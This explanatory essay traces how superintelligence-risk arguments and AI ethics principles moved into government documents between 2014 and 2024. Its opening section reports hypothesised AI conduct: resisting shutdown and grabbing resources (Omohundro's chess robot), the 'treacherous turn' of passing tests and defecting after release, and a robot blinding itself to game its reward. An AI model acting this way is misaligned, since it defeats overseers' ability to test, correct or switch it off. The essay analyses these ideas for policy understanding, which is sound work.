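# How fast AI risk and AI ethics ideas reached governments, 2014 to 2024

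## The two sets of ideas and what counts as reaching a government

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising faces, playing chess or answering questions in ordinary language. Between 2014 and 2024, two sets of ideas about AI moved from books and workshops into official documents, public bodies and law. One is the argument that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task, could escape human control and wipe out humanity. The other is AI ethics principles, which are short lists of values for AI such as fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

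Whether ten years is a short time for ideas to get from a philosopher's book into a statute depends on when each idea began and on what a government must do to count as having taken it up. People can agree on every date and still disagree on both points.

### The superintelligence argument

The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the whole case. Its conclusion is about what he calls an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument that links its premises to chapters, gives the thesis as the claim that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", not a certainty, once machine intelligence takes off.

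The reasoning starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be superb at all of these and have as its only final goal making paperclips, or counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

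Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent, in the sense of being skilled at planning, without working out right and wrong and behaving accordingly. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

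I think the reply works, but it buys less than it seems to.

The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom relies on a much briefer remark for the second point, that an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Someone who expects engineers to get the goals roughly right can fully accept the thesis and still reject Bostrom's conclusion.

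The next claim is that most goals, however harmless they sound, give a machine reasons to seek power and resist shutdown, even if it has no malice towards people. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and credits the underlying idea to the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so by its own scoring almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that allows the shutdown. More computing hardware and energy would let it play more and better chess, so it has reason to take those too. It also has reason to protect its present goal, because a future version that preferred checkers would win fewer chess games.

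Teaching the machine to value the off switch isn't an easy fix either. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues. A machine that scores shutdown too low resists it, and one that scores it too high has reason to make its overseers press the button. If the designers balance the scores so that the machine is indifferent, it has reason to gamble and to force a shutdown unless things go very well. Burden also questions the whole line of reasoning because it assumes that a machine always picks the action with the best expected score. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously work like that.

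A further premise is that the first superintelligence could take control of the Earth's resources. Human extinction would then follow without anybody intending it, because people depend on those resources and their bodies are made of useful atoms.

The part of Bostrom's argument that matters most for governments is his explanation of why people can't just build a superintelligence, test it and correct the mistakes. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, he imagines decades in which smarter machines do turn out safer. Driverless vehicles crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, see excellent behaviour, and release it. But a system with bad goals and enough understanding of its situation would also behave well under test, so that it would be released. Bostrom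 calls the later change of conduct the treacherous turn. He argues that humans have to solve the problem of control beforehand because they would get no second attempt. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he warns that an unfriendly superintelligence could stop people from replacing it, and that "our fate would be sealed".

If a safe machine and a dangerous one would both produce good test results, no number of good results can show that a machine is safe, and a critic may fairly ask what evidence could. A government that accepts the argument has to act without proof, on the ground that proof would come too late.

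### Ancestors of the argument

Hardly any of this was new in 2014. In a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) called the book a revival of an older notion, motivated partly by science fiction. The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might come to dominate humans. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, cited Butler in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He argued briefly that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking.

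Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the danger in more detail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from an existing checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He worried that a machine may finish acting before its owners understand what it is doing, so they should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He wrote this 54 years before Bostrom's book. His example is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold.

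Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that outdid every human at such work could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The movement he helped found wants control solved first, but his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

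Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, also began by trying to build it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to create a safe advanced AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his 2001 design document, described how a benevolent machine mind might work. According to Burden, the institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. Omohundro published the reasoning about shutdown and resources in 2008, and Bostrom published the full statement of orthogonality in 2012. The parts thus appeared over roughly half a century, from people who did not all share the same aims.

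### Where AI ethics came from

The other set of ideas also goes back to Wiener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* names him as the founder, in the mid-1940s, of the field later called computer ethics, which dealt with the conduct of people who build and use computers. Donn Parker, an American specialist in computer crime, published rules of ethics for information processing in 1968. He then led the drafting of a code of conduct that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* (2006) recounts. This field's starting date is also open to dispute. Brey (2009) notes that scholars often date the field to 1985, when the philosophers James Moor and Deborah Johnson published influential work, though they place its early work in the 1940s.

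AI ethics took its format, a short list of principles, from bioethics. Since the late 1970s doctors and medical researchers have worked with four principles: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed these four for AI and added "explicability", which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and who answers for it.

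Research on biased algorithms made the principles urgent. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum analysed how bias enters computer systems. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined a program that courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate among the three systems was about 35 per cent for darker-skinned women and under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

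An official could check numbers like these and name the people the errors had hurt. Bostrom's argument had no such evidence because it concerned harm from AI systems that did not yet exist.

### Five stages of uptake

Uptake here means that a government or an international body adopts an idea. This can be anything from a sentence in a report to a fine, so it helps to split uptake into stages.

| Stage | What the government or international body does | Example |
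|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the idea in an official text, whether or not it agrees | In October 2016 the White House discusses superintelligent AI in a report, and advises that the worry should have little effect on current policy |
| Official position | Endorses the idea as its own view | In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopts principles for AI |
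| Institution | Sets up a body to work on the problem | In November 2023 the United Kingdom launches its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models |
| Binding rule | Enacts a legal duty | In 2024 the European Union adopts its AI Act |
| Rule in force | Makes the duty apply to the people it covers | In February 2025 the AI Act's first bans begin to apply |

Governments need not go through these stages in order, and a country can found an institute without ever passing a law. A rule reaches the last stage, "rule in force", on the date when someone could first break it, which may be later than the date it legally enters into force. The AI Act, for example, legally entered into force in August 2024, six months before any of its bans applied.

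### Lag, and the trouble with starting points

An idea's lag is the year it reached a stated stage minus the year of a stated starting point. For example, 28 countries, by the count in *Timeline of AI safety*, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The lag to that stage is 58 years (2023 − 1965) if counted from Good's paper, or 9 years (2023 − 2014) if counted from Bostrom's book. The table adds other possible starting points, and the White House report of 2016 as an earlier stage.

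| Starting point | Years to the 2016 mention | Years to the 2023 summit |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | 65 | 72 |
| Wiener, 1960 | 56 | 63 |
| Good, 1965 | 51 | 58 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 15 | 22 |
| Omohundro, 2008 lecture | 8 | 15 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 2 | 9 |

Counting from Bostrom instead of Good shortens the lag by 49 years. Ending the count at the first mention instead of the summit shortens it by only seven, but if the count starts in 2014, the lag falls from nine years to two.

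A single paper can have several dates. In a note reproduced in *Good 1964*, Good traces his text to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a draft in April 1963 and a revision in May 1964. A difference of three years hardly matters when the lag is 58 years, but it would matter a great deal if the lag were nine.

The ethics principles show the same spread in lags. The OECD's principles of 2019 came 51 years after Parker's rules of 1968 and 34 years after the work of Moor and Johnson. They came one year after the five principles of Floridi and colleagues if we subtract publication years, but only about six months after them by actual dates, which is a reason not to read much into very short lags.

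The right starting date depends on what is being measured. Counting from 1965 gives the age of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it includes decades in which governments had no such machine to regulate and Good himself was urging people to build one. Counting from 2014 gives the response to a successful book. That is reasonable to measure, but almost any old idea seems to spread quickly if counted from its bestseller. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the British press and found a date in between. The first article to join the two terms appeared in 2007, 16 years before the summit.

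The claim that AI risk reached governments within a decade is true if measured from Bostrom's book to the Bletchley declaration, but false from almost any other starting point. A claim about speed can be checked only if its starting point and the stage that counts as reaching a government are specified. A comparison between two ideas also has to use the same kind of starting point for both, such as first publication or a bestselling book.

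## The first official answers to superintelligence risk, 2015 to 2021

In 2014 the most prominent people repeating Bostrom's argument came from outside philosophy and AI research. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at international level. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race.

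The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and four others, tried to turn this alarm into a statement that AI researchers would sign. In January 2015 it brought people from universities and companies to a private conference in Puerto Rico, and then published an open letter. Thousands of people, including Hawking and Musk, signed it. They asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", but did not mention extinction or ask for the regulation Musk had wanted three months before. Musk soon gave the institute money for the research. In 2017, participants at the institute's conference at Asilomar in California agreed on a list of principles.

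The letter proposed only research, so it was easy to sign and would be easy for a government to agree with. Later in 2015, the Future of Life Institute published another letter, proposing a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, according to its *2015 a year in review*. Governments were already discussing such weapons at the United Nations. They had no such forum for superintelligence, and the argument about its risks got an early hearing at a UN meeting on another subject.

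### A side event in New York

The meeting took place at UN headquarters on 7 October 2015. Georgia's UN mission organised it with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, mainly to present Georgia's national plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom and Tegmark led a briefing there on the present and likely future abilities of AI and autonomous robots.

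Bostrom told the diplomats, as he usually argued, that humans had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that people cause them. The Oxford Martin School, which housed his institute, quoted him in its notice *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015).

UNICRI, which organised the event, focused its account of the day on a different worry, the misuse of AI, especially by terrorists who might use autonomous machines to deliver chemical or nuclear material. A malicious person with a capable drone could do this without superintelligence, and the danger falls well within a crime institute's remit.

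A side event can't adopt anything, and no government took on a duty there. The meeting did have a follow-up, though. In slides from November 2016, UNICRI (2016) presented its Centre on AI and Robotics, which was to spread knowledge about the "risk-benefit duality" of these technologies so that policy debates would be "informed" and "balanced". A centre with such a general purpose had not adopted Bostrom's conclusion, or anything close to it, although on the five-stage scale it looks like a leap to an institution two years after his book.

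### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its request for written comments. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, published the conclusions on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

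The council gave superintelligence four paragraphs. It described Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and granted that in a "dystopian vision" this could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

The council reasoned partly from timing. It accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. General AI here meant a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The covering letter called such a system very unlikely within 20 years. In a footnote, the council recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but that it took them 40 years. The council also doubted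 that there would be an intelligence explosion, because machines might keep improving gradually even after overtaking people.

Elsewhere in the same report, however, the council cited evidence that such forecasts are unreliable. One review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. In a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, so the survey doesn't strictly contradict the covering letter, but it makes "very unlikely" within 20 years seem bold.

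The council also made an argument that depended less on dates. It said the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified, namely dealing with today's problems of security, privacy and safety and investing in research on the longer-term ones. This is sensible if AI improves step by step, because an official who has learned to check the software in self-driving cars is better prepared to check whatever comes next. It works much less well if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, because the dangerous system would pass the checks officials had been practising. The four paragraphs don't address that possibility.

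The council did make some recommendations that fit the worry about general AI. It wanted a federal subcommittee to track AI milestones and report on them to senior officials, the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries, and companies to warn the government if they expected to reach one soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones such as a robot that could do every household chore, or a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn Chinese to French much faster. These recommendations are weak evidence that anyone in the White House shared Bostrom's fear, because an official who cared only about economic competition might have wanted the same monitoring.

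The council took his technical problem more seriously than his conclusion. It quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which gives the example of a cleaning robot that may disable its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. This is an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The council treated it as ordinary engineering, to be learned partly from people who build aircraft and bridges, and called for a mature field of AI safety engineering.

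Particular officials had tasks on bias and autonomous weapons, whereas on superintelligence officials had only to watch for developments and support research. After discussing the ProPublica investigation of risk scores in the courts, the council recommended that federal agencies take extra care over the fairness of AI systems that help to make decisions about individuals. It also said that agencies that paid for such systems in state and local government should review the terms of their grants. A US Defense Department directive from 2012 already required senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development.

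The report's recommendations had no legal force, and Barack Obama left office 100 days after it came out.

### Why the risk side was pleased

Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which feared superintelligence, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The comments that MIRI reproduced help explain why: the commenters requested research and training, which the council could more or less agree to. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to remove a machine's incentive to resist human interference and how to stop it from achieving its goals too literally. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to learn the habits of computer security experts, who look for ways a system could fail before they trust it. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, suggested public funding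 for research on aligning AI with its users' values.

The sceptics were blunter. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, reported that most researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book". He complained about prominent people from other fields who had amplified the idea. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and high-school debate clubs. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become conscious, but the argument doesn't depend on that assumption, since Omohundro's chess robot could resist being switched off without being conscious.

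Smith's comment is the most useful of these because he disagreed with Bostrom's thesis but still called for urgent research on AI safety. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. If both supporters and critics of the thesis wanted safety research, a recommendation to fund it doesn't show which side had persuaded the White House.

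Obama similarly told *Wired* magazine that general AI was still a fairly long way off and that he had directed his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, though he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show it coming. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the comparison of AI with mobile computing and suspected that officials knew better but didn't want to alarm the public. That was a guess, and the council's stated reasons are enough to explain the report.

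### Two parliaments

On the same day as the White House report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector, and asked for a standing commission to examine the social, ethical and legal questions. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for an AI code in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This principle concerns powers that people choose to give machines, not the unintended ones that worried Bostrom. Neither committee could commit the British government to more than a written reply.

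The European Parliament's case is more revealing because its drafts survive. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, which is mostly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. She included a short version of Bostrom's argument in the recitals, the clauses that give a resolution's reasons. She wrote that AI could overtake human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people failed to prepare, it might challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species".

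An amendment from October 2016, preserved on the website Parltrack, would have softened the warning by saying that the challenge would come only "at some future point" and only if nobody monitored the machines closely. By January 2017, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the legal affairs committee had cut all mention of control and survival from the recital. It kept only the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect "in the long-term". Members adopted that wording in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one, according to the tally in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a page in its legislative database.

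Members of the European Parliament dropped the frightening argument in Delvaux's draft but asked for more of the precautions it would support. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a "short-term verification" of results. In the final resolution, Parliament asked for research into possible long-term risks and opportunities, and considered it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines "at all times".

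The resolution was still only a request, because the Parliament can't propose EU laws and has to ask the European Commission to do so. The law that Delvaux's draft requested would have covered developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, so it might well have missed the danger in her recital, which she placed a few decades away.

The charter attached to her draft also applied the four principles of bioethics to robotics engineers, two years before Floridi and colleagues proposed those principles for AI.

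### What 63 federal documents contain

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) gives a broader measure of how much US officials cared than a handful of famous texts can. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, started with the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government listed on its AI website as key strategy papers. He dropped one duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI. He read the remaining 63, about 2,300 pages, and labelled paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned and by their general theme. He also calculated each label's share within each document, so that long documents wouldn't dominate the results.

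One researcher tested whether American AI policy followed an older pattern, in which governments promote technology for growth and national strength, or a newer one that puts social aims first. Ethics came up nearly everywhere but was seldom the main theme.

| Theme | Documents that raise it | Documents where it is the leading theme |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

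Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, but the five most socially oriented problems, including human rights and inequality, made up only about 16 per cent of all the problems mentioned. Officials tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements and drop it when they proposed solutions. They often valued ethics as a means to other goals. The Department of Commerce, for example, worried that people who suspected a system of bias would be slower to adopt it.

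The 63 documents Schiff studied barely mention superintelligence, and he found the public warnings of Hawking and Musk "hardly present". His main results exclude any problem with fewer than 63 mentions, or one per document on average, and artificial general intelligence was among those excluded. The 16 problems he kept had 4,689 mentions in total, or about 293 each. Misinformation and monopolies were also excluded, so a low count doesn't prove that officials thought a problem was science fiction, since they may have thought it was somebody else's job.

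Schiff did all the labelling himself, and another researcher might have drawn the categories differently. Nearly all the documents come from the executive branch, which leaves out hearings in Congress and private lobbying. He also generally skipped footnotes, where the 2016 White House report had put much of its reasoning about general AI. One of the problems he kept, "value alignment", might include a little of Bostrom's concern, though Schiff groups it with fairness and human rights. Even allowing generously for these limits, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House's four paragraphs started a discussion inside the government.

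### Britain's official position

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, was the first of these texts to clearly endorse concern about superintelligence. It was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and most of it dealt with skills, data and research. But it also stated that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring to Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" was a term used by the people who had been warning of this risk, and ministers were now using it in a paper they presented to Parliament.

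The Office for AI, a small UK government unit, was to coordinate departments' assessments of long-term AI safety and risks, and the government promised to monitor progress in AI more closely. Officials were to work with the national security services to treat AI, both narrow and more general, as a top-level security issue. Ministers also pointed to their powers under the National Security and Investment Act, a 2021 law that lets them block company takeovers on security grounds. None of these measures gave AI developers a new duty to make their systems safe.

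The first official position therefore came seven years after Bostrom's book and five years after the White House's mention. Governments changed what they were willing to say about the danger much more than what they offered to do about it. The White House recommended monitoring and research in 2016 while playing down the danger, and the British government promised the same in 2021 while taking the danger seriously.

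One way to tell whether a government adopted an idea or only acknowledged it is to ask what else in its text would have to go if the idea were removed. The European Parliament effectively tested this when it dropped the warning, and its requests then became stronger. The White House report might have lost its recommendations on milestones, but by the council's own account nearly everything else would have stayed. In Britain, the Office for AI would have lost an assignment. That is limited uptake, but it sets 2021 apart from earlier years, when governments mostly listened, agreed that research was worthwhile, and continued as before.

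Governments were not solely to blame for this. The Puerto Rico signatories had asked for research, as had Bostrom's institute in 2016. Few people had asked for rules, so it would be unfair to call governments slow to adopt them. The British plan also showed how much work remained, since one of the Office for AI's first tasks was to assess whether the government had the technical expertise to judge the risk.

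## Ethics principles and their adoption by the OECD and UNESCO

Forty-two countries had already shared an official position on AI ethics for more than two years when British ministers endorsed the worry about superintelligence in September 2021. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference of 5 to 8 January 2017 is part of that position's history. People who feared superintelligence were well represented there. All three founders of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017), and Bostrom's institute also sent people.

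The organisers polled attendees beforehand, turned the answers into a list of candidate principles, and kept only those that 90 per cent of the scientists accepted, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. Twenty-three principles passed, and the last five concern longer-term issues, including existential risk, AI that improves itself, and superintelligence. The wording made agreement easy. Under Principle 21, planning against catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to "their expected impact", so a researcher who expected no impact could accept the principle without planning for those risks.

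Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, writes that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar list and that more than a dozen other sets of principles followed. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a lower and more exact count of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, plus 3,923 other people. Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre whose founders spoke at Asilomar, and the fact that other sets came later doesn't show that the Asilomar list influenced them. Some lists came earlier. Clarke's catalogue of such documents includes 2016 entries for the British Standards Institute and the European Parliament.

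Japan had also started before Asilomar. In April 2016 it hosted a meeting of G7 technology ministers and proposed that they work towards common principles for AI development. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), a set of slides by a senior OECD official, lists that meeting first in its account of the OECD's work on AI.

Companies had their own reasons to publish principles. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and released its AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons. The University of Montreal launched a declaration on responsible AI the same year, a few months after the House of Lords committee proposed its five principles.

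### What the lists had in common

Two studies counted the principles in AI ethics documents. For *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched for guidelines in English and a few other European languages. They found 84, of which 88 per cent dated from after 2016, then labelled the ethical statements in each by hand and grouped the labels into 11 principles. For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose 36 prominent documents, identified 47 principles in them and sorted these into eight themes. They counted a document towards a theme if it contained at least one of the theme's principles.

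The two sets of categories overlap only roughly.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness and justice | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Freedom and autonomy, or human control | 40% | 69% |

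Jobin and colleagues also found beneficence (doing good) in 49 per cent of documents, trust in 33 per cent, sustainability in 17 per cent, dignity in 15 per cent and solidarity in 7 per cent. Fjeld and colleagues' other two themes were professional responsibility, which appeared in 78 per cent of documents, and the promotion of human values, which appeared in 69 per cent.

The two figures for privacy differ so much that quoting either alone could mislead. Prominent documents tend to be long and thorough, and a broad theme is easy to satisfy. The Asilomar list, which was in Fjeld's sample, has no principle about bias, but it could still count towards the 100 per cent figure for fairness because that theme also covered sharing AI's benefits widely. Jobin and colleagues warned that people used the same word for different things. Transparency, for example, might mean publishing source code or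 telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

Neither the 11 principles nor the eight themes included superintelligence. The closest was a principle about considering long-term effects, which Fjeld and colleagues placed under professional responsibility.

### Twelve months at the OECD

The OECD adopted its AI principles a year after deciding to draft them, according to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group. The group met in Paris in September and November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee approved a final draft on 14–15 March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

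Governments took part from the beginning. Of the 55 people on the OECD group's membership list, 33 came from national delegations or the European Commission. Four represented business, two the trade unions, two civil society and one the engineers' association IEEE. The other 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, two companies that were trying to build general AI. Nobody on the list came from the Future of Life Institute, Bostrom's institute or the Cambridge centre.

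Business and unions both claimed some credit. USCIB (2019), an American business lobby, welcomed principles that were "not prescriptive". TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, had asked for much more in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written after the first meeting: compulsory testing, audits for bias and money to help workers change jobs. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"* welcomed the promise of a "fair transition" for workers, which governments were to pursue through talks with unions and employers, but the compulsory testing had been dropped.

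Governments kept the experts' structure of five principles and five policy recommendations, but they clearly changed the definition of an AI system. The experts' version, in the OECD report on their deliberations, described a system that perceives its environment, turns what it perceives into models, and uses the models to work out options. Ministers cut those three steps and kept only the opening, about a machine that pursues objectives set by humans, and a line on varying levels of autonomy.

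### What became of the 23 Asilomar principles

The full Asilomar list, which the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces, can be set against the OECD's text of 2019.

| Asilomar, 2017 | Nearest match in the OECD text, 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1. Aim research at beneficial AI | "Beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" |
| 2. Fund research on beneficial use | Investment in research, including on social, legal and ethical questions |
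| 3. Link researchers with policymakers | Cooperation between governments and other interested groups |
| 4. Cooperation among researchers | Sharing of AI knowledge |
| 5. No racing that cuts corners on safety | None; governments should encourage competition |
| 6. Safety | Systems "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle |
| 7. Ability to find out why a system did harm | Traceable data, processes and decisions |
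| 8. Explanations when AI helps decide court cases | Explanations for anyone a system affects |
| 9. Responsibility of designers and builders | Accountability of those who build or run AI |
| 10. AI goals that match human values | None |
| 11. Dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Human rights and democratic values, plus fairness and labour rights |
| 12–13. Privacy, liberty and control of one's data | Privacy, data protection and freedom, without personal control of data |
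| 14–15. Shared benefits and prosperity | Inclusive growth and fairly shared benefits |
| 16. Humans choose what to delegate to AI | "Capacity for human determination", where appropriate |
| 17. No subversion of civic processes | Respect for democratic values |
| 18. No arms race in autonomous weapons | None |
| 19. No strong assumptions about AI's limits | None |
| 20. Care in proportion to a profound change in life on Earth | None |
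| 21. Planning for catastrophic and existential risks | None; only general risk management |
| 22. Strict controls on self-improving AI | None |
| 23. Superintelligence only for the benefit of all | None |

Fifteen of the 23 Asilomar principles have some counterpart in the OECD's, though often a vague one. All five of the longer-term principles are missing, as is principle 10, on alignment. The OECD asked the people who build and run AI to respect human values, but not to make sure that a machine's own goals match those values. The OECD's safety principle is also weaker. At Asilomar, systems were to be safe "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", while the OECD asked only that they pose no unreasonable safety risk.

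The expert group's mission explains the omission of extinction risk better than its membership does. The group included people from OpenAI and DeepMind who knew the argument well. But according to Wyckoff, its mission was "to scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI", and a warning about extinction does little for adoption. A list of principles could still cover the subject. Three days after the OECD's ministers met, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body with government backing, published principles that encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence.

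*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows an idea from constitutional law that helps explain what did survive. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Someone worried about faulty medical software and someone worried about the treacherous turn can both endorse safety throughout a system's life. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements as a way for the two camps to cooperate. But officials can then carry out the agreed measure with only the medical software in mind.

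In May 2024, five years after adopting its AI principles, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". This restored a small part of the lost material. The wording covers a broken hiring program as well as Omohundro's chess robot, but it does not solve the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues described.

### The G20 and UNESCO

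The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed its AI principles in May 2019, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). China and Russia did not sign, although two Russians had sat on the expert group. In June, leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, met in Osaka and welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text. China and Russia both accepted this version, which was explicitly non-binding.

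UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, took longer than the OECD and covered more countries. Its members commissioned a text on AI ethics in November 2019, experts drafted it in 2020, governments negotiated it in 2021, and all 193 member states adopted it that November. The United States had left UNESCO and took no part in the vote. Countries apply the text voluntarily, according to the OECD's policy database entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

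UNESCO's text is more specific than the OECD's in places. It opposes using AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance, neither of which the OECD text names. China also endorsed UNESCO's text. It seems far more likely that its government expected few consequences from signing than that it meant to change its practices.

### Whether principles cost anything

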